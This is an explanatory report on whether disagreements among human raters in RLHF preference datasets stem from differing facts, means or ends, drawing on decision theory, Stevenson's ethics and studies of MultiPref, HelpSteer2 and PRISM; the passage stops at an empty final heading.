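# Separating disagreements about facts, means and ends in human preference data

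## What does it mean to disagree about facts, means or ends?

Preference data are records of which of two or more language model responses a person judged better. Developers use them to train chatbots because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can explain what makes it good. A person who compares or scores responses for this purpose is called a rater, and the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

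Raters often disagree, and for different reasons. On a question of school policy, they may disagree about facts because they hold conflicting beliefs about pupils. They may agree about pupils but disagree about means because they expect different results from the same rule. Or they may disagree about ends because they want different things for children. More evidence could resolve some of these disagreements but not others. Preference data usually record only the raters' choices, so a developer who trains on them cannot tell which kind of disagreement was involved.

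### How several judgements become one score

Data collection starts with a prompt, which is a user's question or request. A model writes two responses, and several raters compare them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two such datasets. In MultiPref, four raters judge each pair. Each rater picks the better response or calls a tie, and marks any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the difference between a rater's two scores is used as the comparison.

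In an invented case, a user asks whether a school should ban phones. Response A supports a ban and response B opposes it. Four raters compare the responses, and their choices depend on three premises.

| Rater | Phones harm learning | A ban would cut phone use | Attainment matters more than pupils' freedom | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | doubts | accepts | accepts | B |
| 2 | accepts | doubts | accepts | B |
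| 3 | accepts | accepts | rejects | B |
| 4 | accepts | accepts | accepts | A |

Rater 4 differs from each of the others on exactly one premise. The dataset records the 3 to 1 result for B but not these differences.

The developer now needs an aggregation rule to turn the raters' judgements into a single training signal. Majority vote labels the pair "B" and discards rater 4's choice. Pooling turns each rater's choice into a separate training example, three for B and one for A. Both are common, and accounts differ on which is standard. Zhang and colleagues call majority vote standard, while *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes pooling as part of the standard pipeline.

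Next comes the reward model, a model that the developer trains on the preference data to give each response a score, or reward. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks response A over response B. On the right, r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the rewards so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

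For the phone question, suppose that no other data bear on the pair. With pooled labels, the best fit puts the probability of B at three quarters, which corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. The majority label records only that B won, so the fit keeps improving as the gap widens, and only other data or a limit on training will stop the gap from growing.

Finally, the developer trains the language model itself to produce responses with higher rewards, usually with a penalty for straying far from its starting behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution for an idealised version of this step. In that solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. A reward gap of ln 3 in favour of B therefore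 multiplies the odds of B against A by 3 to the power β, which is 3 when β is 1 and 243 when β is 5. As a result, when people prefer B by three to one, the trained model can end up giving B almost every time.

Halpern and colleagues point out that this procedure implicitly treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one shared truth. That assumption is reasonable for four people guessing the weight of an ox, but it fits the phone panel badly. Everyone on the panel reported their own view correctly, and the three who chose B would need quite different things to change their minds.

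### A test for telling the kinds apart

One way to classify a dispute between raters is to ask what would end it. The dispute is factual if they would make the same choice once they held the same beliefs about how the world is. It is instrumental if they would make the same choice only once they also held the same beliefs about what each option would bring about. In that case, they share a goal but differ about which response or action would serve it. The dispute is terminal if they would still choose differently after both steps, because they want different things for their own sake.

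Raters 1 and 4 disagree about whether phones harm learning, and if they agreed on that, they would choose the same response. Raters 2 and 4 agree about phones and learning but disagree about what a ban would do. Raters 3 and 4 agree on both questions and still choose different responses, so their disagreement is terminal, meaning it is about ends.

The result of the test can depend on which beliefs the raters come to share. Raters 1 and 4 would agree either way, choosing A if both thought phones harmful and B if both thought them harmless. Raters 3 and 4 would also agree on B if both came to think phones harmless, since a ban would then restrict freedom without any benefit. Their dispute is still not factual, because they already hold the same beliefs and disagree. A difference in ends can thus affect raters' choices under some beliefs but not others, so the test should use the beliefs the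 raters would hold if they were well informed.

An instrumental dispute is also a dispute about what is true. "A ban would cut phone use" and "phones harm learning" are both claims about cause and effect in the world. The first is instrumental because it concerns what the ban would bring about, while the second is true or false whether or not this school bans phones. If the user had asked whether the school should hand out free phones, harm to learning would be an effect of that option, and a dispute about it would be instrumental. The classification therefore depends on the question being asked and can't be determined from the disputed sentence alone.

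A disagreement about means can be hard to distinguish from a disagreement about facts. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe two people who watch a robot on a grid and both want it to reach a treasure quickly. One believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and so prefers the path that heads left. The other thinks that left is a dead end and prefers the other path. They share a goal but disagree about which path serves it, because they hold different beliefs about the grid. Either a trial run or a map would settle the disagreement.

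Disagreements about means have their own class mainly because outcomes can test a claim about what an option does. If some schools ban phones, for example, someone can measure how much pupils use them afterwards, and people who share a goal also know what to measure. The economist Milton Friedman (1966) made a similar point about the minimum wage in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay that first appeared in 1953. He thought supporters and opponents mostly agree that everyone should earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will reduce poverty, while opponents predict that it will increase poverty by putting people out of work, and better economics could in principle decide between them. He allowed that two people might agree on everything a law would do and still differ on whether it was desirable. He believed that most disputes over economic policy in the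 West come from differing predictions, but he called this a judgement to be tested against evidence.

### Ends, and things that look like ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) defines a terminal goal as an end in itself and an instrumental goal as a means to an end. In the paper's example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that cooks for her should serve more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second, even though it observed the same choice in both.

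Decision theory gives the distinction a more exact form. In the 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sets out a simple decision-maker that ranks actions by expected utility: for each outcome, multiply how much it is worth by how likely the action makes it, and add up the results. Terminal values sit in the worths and beliefs in the probabilities. Instrumental values have no independent place. Someone who wants to give a sick sister penicillin stops wanting to on learning that it would harm her, though the wish to save her has not changed. One further split, common in decision theory, separates beliefs about the state of the world from beliefs about effects:

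EU(a) = Σ_s Σ_o P(s) · P(o | a, s) · U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sums run over every possible state of the world s and every outcome o. P(s) is the probability of state s, P(o | a, s) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o in that state, and U(o) is the value of that outcome. Raters with a factual disagreement differ in P(s), those with an instrumental disagreement differ in P(o | a, s), and those with a terminal disagreement differ in U(o).

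Some made-up numbers for the phone panel illustrate this. Let p be a rater's probability that phones harm learning and q their probability that a ban would cut phone use. Suppose the learning regained is worth 10 if both are true, and the freedom lost is worth 4. A rater favours the ban when p × q × 10 exceeds the value they place on the lost freedom. Rater 4 has p and q both at 0.9, gets 8.1 and chooses A. Rater 1 has p at 0.2 and q at 0.9, while rater 2 has p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, so both get 1.8 and choose B. Rater 3 has the same probabilities as rater 4 and also gets 8.1, but values the lost freedom at 9 and so chooses B.

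It can be hard to tell what a real person's ends are. Yudkowsky gives an example close to the phone ban, in which two people argue about banning guns. One expects a ban to reduce crime and the other expects it to increase crime. Both think crime is bad, so this part of their disagreement is instrumental. But the opponent of the ban may also care about freedom, either as a terminal value or for what it leads to. The same uncertainty applies to rater 3. If this rater values pupils' freedom because children who manage their own phones learn self-control, then the disagreement with rater 4 is at least partly about means. The panel is a clean case only because the example stipulates the raters' ends. Yudkowsky thinks that people often don't know where their own values came from, which suggests that asking rater 3 might not be enough.

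### Stevenson's distinction

The idea behind the test is older than machine learning. The philosopher Charles L. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude in *Facts and Values* (1963), a collection of essays that go back to 1937. Two doctors who give different causes for an illness disagree in belief, and their beliefs cannot both be true. Two friends choosing where to eat together disagree in attitude if each favors a restaurant that the other opposes, since they cannot both have their way.

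Stevenson held that most moral arguments involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. When a union says that wages ought to rise and a company says that they ought not, the two sides may disagree about the cost of living or the company's profits. But their disagreement in attitude determines which beliefs are relevant, so wage levels of fifty years ago don't matter even if both sides agree on them. The argument also normally ends once the company comes to favor higher pay, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living.

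Stevenson also wrote that people who are for and against the same thing would often stop disagreeing if they "knew the precise nature and consequences" of it. The phrase contains both steps of the test, since a thing's nature concerns how the world is and its consequences are its effects. Stevenson classed disagreement about either one as disagreement in belief. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates this with two medical researchers who want to cure the same disease but disagree about whether a treatment would work. This is disagreement in belief on Stevenson's scheme and instrumental disagreement on the threefold one.

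Stevenson did not think that shared beliefs would always bring agreement in attitude. A sympathetic person and a cold one might both know everything about the effects of a public dole, and one might still call it good and the other bad. A poor man and a rich man might disagree in the same way out of self-interest. Stevenson called this a logical possibility and declined to say how often it happens. He thought it somewhat useful to assume that agreement on the facts will bring agreement in attitude, because the assumption leads people to look for the beliefs on which they differ. Friedman was more willing to predict that it would, at least for economic policy.

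Stevenson insisted that a disagreement about attitudes need not be a disagreement in attitude. If one person thinks that most voters will favour a tax and another thinks they won't, the two disagree in belief, whatever either feels about the tax. Similarly, a rater who picks B because they think most parents would dislike a phone ban is making a factual claim about parents, which a survey could show to be wrong. Stevenson's definitions describe people who want to change each other's minds, but raters typically never meet. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* deals with this by separating the activity of having a disagreement from the state of being in one, and raters' disagreements are of the second kind.

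### What falls outside the three kinds

Some conflicting labels reflect no real disagreement. Raters get tired, misread a response or click the wrong button, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue and interface design among the things that shift their judgements. Others have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Mistakes can be hard to tell from factual disagreements, because a rater may accept a false statement either by missing it while skimming or by reading it and believing it.

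Unclear prompts can also cause disagreement. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Raters who prefer different responses may just have understood the request differently. The phone question is also unclear, since a ban could cover lessons or the whole school day, and two raters with identical beliefs and values could disagree about which the user meant.

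Zhang and colleagues found that much of the disagreement in their datasets came from taste in style, such as how long an answer should be, whether it should use headings, or which of two comic poems is funnier. A liking for short answers can survive any amount of shared information, so strictly it would count as terminal under the test. But some taste is instrumental, as when a rater wants more detail because it helps a beginner to understand. We set taste aside for practical reasons. It concerns the wording of a response rather than its subject, and a model can write briefly for one user and at length for another without either of them losing anything, whereas a school can't both ban phones and allow them.

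## What do raters disagree about in existing preference datasets?

Sorting real disagreements by kind requires knowing what each rater chose. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, notes that few preference datasets keep this information. Developers usually publish one combined label per pair, and some drop contested pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) removed a pair if even the three raters who agreed most were more than two points apart, on the reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important.

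Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had published only combined labels. Their study provides the most direct evidence on why raters disagree about chatbot responses in general, although it doesn't separate disagreements about facts, means and ends.

### How often raters diverge

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 about 12,000. Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if its raters disagreed about which response was better, but they left out pairs on which every rater gave a tie or only a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they treated a gap of one point between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred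 one response and others significantly preferred the other.

Lack of expertise probably doesn't explain most of this disagreement. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Jha found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Chance could produce some of these reversals, since each group had only two members.

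### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed on the causes. The table shows the share of diverging pairs with each cause. A pair could have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

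| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% | none of the three |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% | taste or instrumental |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% | taste or instrumental |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | taste |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | instrumental |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | instrumental or terminal |
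| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% | factual |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | instrumental or terminal |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | instrumental, terminal or taste |
| Errors | False claims and broken output | 14% | 24% | factual, or a slip |

The last column is this report's interpretation. Zhang and colleagues did not sort the causes this way or test whether the sorting is right.

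The percentages are also rough. The three coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The samples had only 50 to 100 pairs, so a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 to 11 percentage points.

HelpSteer2's two zeros come from the prompts its developers chose. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), they excluded harmful, illegal and profane content, so raters rarely had a reason to disagree about safety. Some of MultiPref's prompts, by contrast, came from a collection about harmful requests. How often each kind of disagreement appears therefore depends partly on the choice of prompts.

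### Where the sorting is forced

Response length is the most common cause of disagreement, and disagreements about it are hard to classify. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explained in 53 words that it depends on the person. A preference for the short response may be a matter of taste, but it may also rest on a belief that someone buying a present will stop reading a long list. A trial with real users could test that belief.

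Disagreement about complexity is more clearly about means. When a user says they have heard of Schrödinger's cat but don't know what it is, most raters presumably want the user to understand it. They differ over which explanation would achieve that.

Disputes over refusals can be about risk or about principle. One user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The model rejected the idea in one response and offered some methods in the other. A rater who prefers the rejection may believe that hitting a pet makes it fearful and teaches it nothing. If so, evidence about animal training could change their mind. But they may also think it is wrong to hurt an animal even when it works, and then the evidence would make no difference. Another user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. Raters who favoured a refusal may have feared that the ideas would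 help a real plot, or thought that a model should never assist with such a theme.

Some refusals depend on a question of fact rather than values, such as whether an expression has an answer. When a model was asked for "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", one response said the expression could not be evaluated, while the other offered an interpretation.

Raters may disagree about a response that contains an error because they disagree about the facts, but Zhang and colleagues give two other explanations: errors can be hard to spot, and raters may differ over how much they matter. In one HelpSteer2 example, a response recommended solving an algebra problem with the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers that does not solve the problem. Raters who preferred this response may have believed the claim, skimmed past it, or noticed the error and thought something else mattered more. *Tracing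 How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how raters read, found that they tend to skip the later parts of responses. This makes oversights plausible, although the study found no link between reading less of a response and disagreeing more.

MultiPref provides some further evidence, because its raters also judged which response was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. If a rater thinks response A is at least as good as B on all three criteria and better on one, the rater should choose A, however they weigh the criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 2,707 comparisons. Predictions from a rater's own criterion scores were wrong 0.6% of the time, compared with 28.8% for predictions from the other raters' average scores on the same pair.

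So raters often disagree about which response is more truthful or helpful before they weigh the criteria against each other. This suggests that beliefs about facts and means matter more than the table implies. However, the rule makes no prediction when the criteria conflict, so the comparison leaves out the pairs that would reveal different priorities. Raters may also have chosen a response first and filled in the criteria to match, which would explain why their own scores fit so well. Two raters who disagree about what is "helpful" may also have different ideas of what the user ought to get.

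### Answers with no stable preference behind them

Sorting a disagreement by kind assumes that each rater had a view. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this in two datasets by looking for people who had judged the same thing, or nearly the same thing, more than once. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called a person's two scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

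Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person had given very different scores to an identical response to an identical prompt. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases, formed a preference on the spot in 14, and was confused or inattentive in four. Only one case seemed to involve a real but unsettled opinion. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. These cases illustrate instability but can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

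The overall rate of inconsistent scoring is harder to estimate. For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 closely matched pairs (20%), but in an appendix check they report them in 55% of about 44,000 pairs. For PluriHarms the rate is 36%, based on only seven pairs of similar prompts. In the three pairs that made the same request in different words, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some readers might see differences between them.

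Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether unstable answers change a majority verdict. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency. Next they simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with a score of 50 as the cut-off. Filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the majority labels, as mentioned earlier. The more consistent raters also scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

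This shows that the choice of raters can change the label, but not that the discarded answers carried no information. In the detailed results, the label flipped for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Some of the flips may therefore have come from changing the pool of raters, whichever half was kept.

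The measure is also open to question, because a rater who carefully judges some prompts about privacy dangerous and others harmless will look less consistent than one who condemns them all equally. Filtering raters by this measure could remove people who judge risks case by case, and with them some real disagreement about facts or ends. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. The evidence is indirect, since *PluriHarms* (2026) covers only raters in the United States and asks about prompts rather than responses.

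### Raters who would accept either response

A rater may have a stable view and still not care much which response wins, because both are good enough. If two such raters pick different responses, the dataset records a disagreement, even though neither would say they disagree. *Hidden Consensus* illustrates this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined Malaya. Two people who know this history might accept both dates and still choose differently if they had to pick one.

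The study asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each response to a prompt as acceptable or not, rather than choose one. The prompts covered topics such as religion, language and work, and each came with three responses. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts, giving 321 judgements. In 70% of these, the participant accepted more than one response. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants, so keeping only one winner would discard a response that most of the panel accepted.

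The 79% mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and is little evidence of whether they agreed on particular ones. They accepted 625 of 963 responses (65%), and if those approvals had fallen at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The 70% is more relevant here because it concerns what a single person is willing to accept. But someone can find two responses acceptable and still strongly prefer one. The study did not ask participants to choose, so we can't tell how often a forced choice would have produced a false disagreement.

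MultiPref raters could express indifference by marking a tie. *ResponseRank* reports that about 26% of judgements were ties, and its experiments ignored them in training. Developers who do the same lose much of the evidence that raters would have been content with either response.

### What disputes about values look like

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studies written answers because choices between responses reveal little about what people want from a model. PRISM asked its 1,500 participants to describe in a few sentences how an AI model should behave, and the paper codes their answers for about 50 values. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value was requested in more than 23%.

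People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted to hear every side and decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that are unpopular or that others find offensive. A reward model trained on the choices of all three groups would get conflicting signals about what a truthful answer is.

Other wishes conflicted. Among the 15% of participants who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Among the 11% who mentioned guardrails (limits on what a model will say or do), 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them. These figures are approximate, because two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). Participants wrote down whatever came to mind first, so many who didn't mention a subject may still have had views on it.

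Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale consider the conflict over guardrails moral rather than empirical. This seems right for participants who called guardrails censorship and wanted the truth even if it hurts. But one participant complained that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. This participant may want vulnerable users to be safe as much as supporters of guardrails do, but disagree about the means because they think refusals leave those users worse off.

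People who share an end can also choose in ways that work against it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of these contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the response with the most mistakes. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. That user might sincerely have asked for truthfulness in the survey. If so, their choice would come from a belief about vaccines, though it could easily be mistaken for a difference in values.

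In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited the values in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic that contains a chosen and a rejected response for each conversation. Five researchers assigned each of 6,501 entries to one of seven values. Seeking practical information accounted for 37% of entries and seeking knowledge for its own sake for 31%. Justice and the rights of people and animals accounted for only 3%.

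Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier to label the whole dataset, and found nearly the same mix of values among chosen and rejected responses. Justice and rights, for example, made up 1.76% of both. The labels therefore seem to describe what a conversation is about rather than why a rater preferred one reply. This is partly because the two versions of a conversation differ only in the final reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each. HH-RLHF has just one verdict per pair, so it can't show whether raters disagreed. The audit does suggest that conversations about rights and justice, where people's ends often clash, are a small part of this widely used dataset.

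### How much disagreement could be sorted at all

Disagreements about facts, means or ends are most likely to appear in pairs with refusals or errors, which can be roughly counted using the frequencies from Zhang and colleagues. In MultiPref, 5% of diverging pairs contain one refusal and one response that complied, and 20% contain two refusals. These groups don't overlap, so refusals play a part in at least 25% of diverging pairs. The safety and capability labels probably describe the reasons for these same refusals. If they do, adding the 14% of pairs with errors means that at most 39% involve a refusal or an error. The corresponding range for HelpSteer2 is 24% to 28%.

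By this count, between a quarter and two fifths of recorded disagreement could be sorted into disagreements about facts, means and ends. That is about 10% to 15% of all pairs in MultiPref and 6% to 7% in HelpSteer2. If the labels overlap less than assumed, the upper limit rises to 59% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2.

Some of these candidates would not count as disagreements about means, because a rater missed an error, had no stable view or merely disliked the tone of a refusal. None of the studies reports how many. Including disputes about style could raise the count by much more, since length alone plays a part in about four in ten diverging pairs. Disagreement about means is the most common kind in both datasets if most raters who care about length are thinking about what helps the user, but the narrower count is the right one if they are mostly expressing taste.

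The share also depends on the subject. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health, describes the disagreement it found as "framework-based and normative". A dataset of policy questions like the school phone ban would probably contain many more disputes about facts, means and ends than MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which consist largely of everyday requests to chatbots.

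## Can recorded choices alone show which kind of disagreement it is?

A rater's choice depends on both beliefs and values, and the record keeps only the combined result. Suppose a rater scores response A by multiplying the chance that it will help the user by how much the help would be worth, and then subtracting a cost, such as the time it takes to read:

score = probability of benefit × size of benefit − cost

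Suppose one rater thinks response A has a 90% chance of helping and values the help at 1, while another gives it a 45% chance but values the help at 2. If both subtract a penalty of 0.5, the first scores A at 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the second at 0.45 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.4. If response B scores 0, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that both raters will choose A about 60% of the time. Even a thousand choices from each rater on this pair would not reveal that their beliefs and values differ.

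With a small change to the phone panel, all three kinds of disagreement would produce the same difference in choices. Raters 1 and 2 each expect a ban to bring 1.8 in regained learning and put the lost freedom at 4, so the ban scores −2.2 for both. Rater 3 expects 8.1 in regained learning. If rater 3 put the lost freedom at 10.3 instead of 9, the ban would also score −2.2, and all three raters would choose A about 10% of the time. Rater 4, for whom the ban scores 4.1, would choose A about 98% of the time. Rater 4 disagrees with rater 1 about a fact, with rater 2 about means and with rater 3 about ends, so these choice rates alone could not show which kind of disagreement it is.

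New information would separate rater 3 from the other two. If everyone became certain that phones harm learning and that a ban would cut phone use, the ban would score 6 for raters 1 and 2, who would almost always choose A. It would score −0.3 for rater 3, who would still choose B more often than A. But preference datasets normally record one choice per rater on each pair, and raters get no new information before or after choosing.

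Economists have the same problem. A teenager who leaves school early may expect little extra pay from staying, or may expect a lot and not care much about money. Manski pointed out in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that observed choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Researchers therefore commonly assume what people expect, then infer their preferences from their choices. Manski thought it better to measure expectations by asking people for their subjective probabilities.

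### What bets can reveal

A famous result in decision theory seems to contradict this. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage showed that a person's choices could reveal both their beliefs and their values if the choices satisfied certain axioms. *Context-dependent Utilities*, by Gaifman and Liu, summarises the framework. An act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. If someone's preferences among acts satisfy the axioms, they maximise expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits their preferences.

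Bets can separate a person's beliefs from their values. For example, someone might choose between a bet that pays £100 if phones harm learning and one that pays £100 if they don't. Because the prize is the same, the choice shows which they think is more likely. Comparing these bets with bets on events with known odds can narrow down the probability they assign. Once their beliefs are known, their other choices show how much they value each consequence.

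The method works only if the prize is worth the same in every state. Health insurance is a standard case where this fails, because money may be worth more to someone who is ill. Suppose one person thinks they have a 20% chance of falling ill, and would value money four times as much if they did. Another thinks their chance is 50% and values money equally in sickness and in health. Both are indifferent between receiving £100 if ill and £100 if well, the first because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1, and the second because they think the two states are equally likely. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same in both states will wrongly conclude that the first person, like the second, expects illness with a probability of 50%.

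The problem is general. If P(s) is the probability of state s and U(s, o) is the value of outcome o in that state, then for any positive number k(s):

P(s) · U(s, o) = [P(s) · k(s)] · [U(s, o) / k(s)]

The numbers k(s) can be chosen so that the new probabilities still add up to one. The expected utility of every act stays the same, so no choice between acts can tell the two descriptions apart. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome may vary with the state. If it may vary in any way, even an unlimited record of choices cannot determine a person's beliefs without a further assumption.

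A different kind of question can replace the assumption. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries that specify the chance of each combination of state and prize. People don't need their own beliefs to compare these lotteries, so their answers show how much they value each prize in each state. If the two sets of preferences agree within each state and meet the standard axioms, they determine the person's probabilities uniquely. For the phone question, this would mean asking raters which response would be better if phones did harm learning.

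In ordinary preference data, raters don't bet on whether a claim is true, and no prize stays fixed across their choices. The value of a response also depends on the facts in dispute. Advice to ban phones could be very valuable if phones harm learning, and worse than no advice if they don't.

### What repeated labels and ties add

Some information is missing from a dataset for the simpler reason that developers don't record who made each choice or whether the rater had a preference at all. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out how much anonymous two-way choices leave undetermined, without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula or any other model of reward.

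They give each rater a leaning on each pair, from 1 for someone who always prefers A to −1 for someone who always prefers B. Three quantities then describe the raters as a group:

- μ is their average leaning.
- τ is the variance of the leanings across raters, which Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement.
- α is the average probability that a rater has no strict preference, for example because the responses seem tied or impossible to compare.

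When the interface forces a choice, raters without a preference are assumed to toss a fair coin. The probability that a randomly chosen rater picks A is then (1 + μ) / 2. Enough anonymous choices therefore fix μ, but they leave open every combination of τ and α that satisfies two limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The range is widest when the choices split evenly, so that μ is 0. Three quite different groups of raters could produce that split.

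| Raters | τ | α | Same rater gives two different answers | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All waver between A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% of the time | none |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | never | none |
| Nobody prefers either, so all guess | 0 | 1 | 50% of the time | all |

An uneven split narrows the range of possible explanations, but the range is still wide. Suppose a large group chose B over A by three to one, as the phone panel did, which makes μ equal to −0.5. Three quarters of the group may firmly oppose a ban and a quarter firmly support it, with τ at 0.75 and α at 0. Or nobody may support a ban, because half oppose it and the other half have no preference and guess, with τ at 0.25 and α at 0.5.

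The last two columns of the table show what extra data would help. If the same raters judge a pair twice, the developer can compare how often two different raters disagree with how often one rater gives two different answers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these rates is exactly τ / 2. Letting raters abstain or mark a tie reveals α. A developer with both kinds of data can recover all three quantities, but without them, any method for telling two such groups apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of the groups.

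This matters because the groups need different treatment. A developer might average out the first group's wavering, train a separate model for each half of the second group, and ask the third group for more information or leave the pair out.

The extra data is hard to collect properly because the proof assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, given the rater's leaning. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will make persistent disagreement look larger than it is. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement in language data, cites a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four tasks. If raters were equally inconsistent on an evenly split preference pair, the gap would be 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and τ would be 0.5, half of its maximum.

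The method also needs many labels. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated data built from their own proofs, with 512 anonymous labels for each pair and up to 64 repeats. MultiPref has four raters per pair. A developer could pool similar pairs to get more labels, but would have to assume that raters disagree about those pairs in the same way.

Even perfect estimates would not separate facts, means and ends. Saravanan and colleagues note that stable differences between raters may come from lasting values, different rating standards or different readings of the task. Stable beliefs would also produce such differences. In the adjusted phone panel, raters 1, 2 and 3 all have a leaning of about −0.8. They would contribute equally to τ however often a developer asked them, and none would have a reason to abstain.

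Asking raters to rank more responses at once reveals more about the groups they form, but has the same limit. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* proves that comparisons of two responses cannot identify the different preferences hidden in a population of users, while rankings of three or more can. For example, suppose half of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Only the full rankings show that B is the compromise in the first population and A in the second, but even they don't show whether the two halves differ in their beliefs or in what they want.

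### Recovering goals when beliefs are wrong

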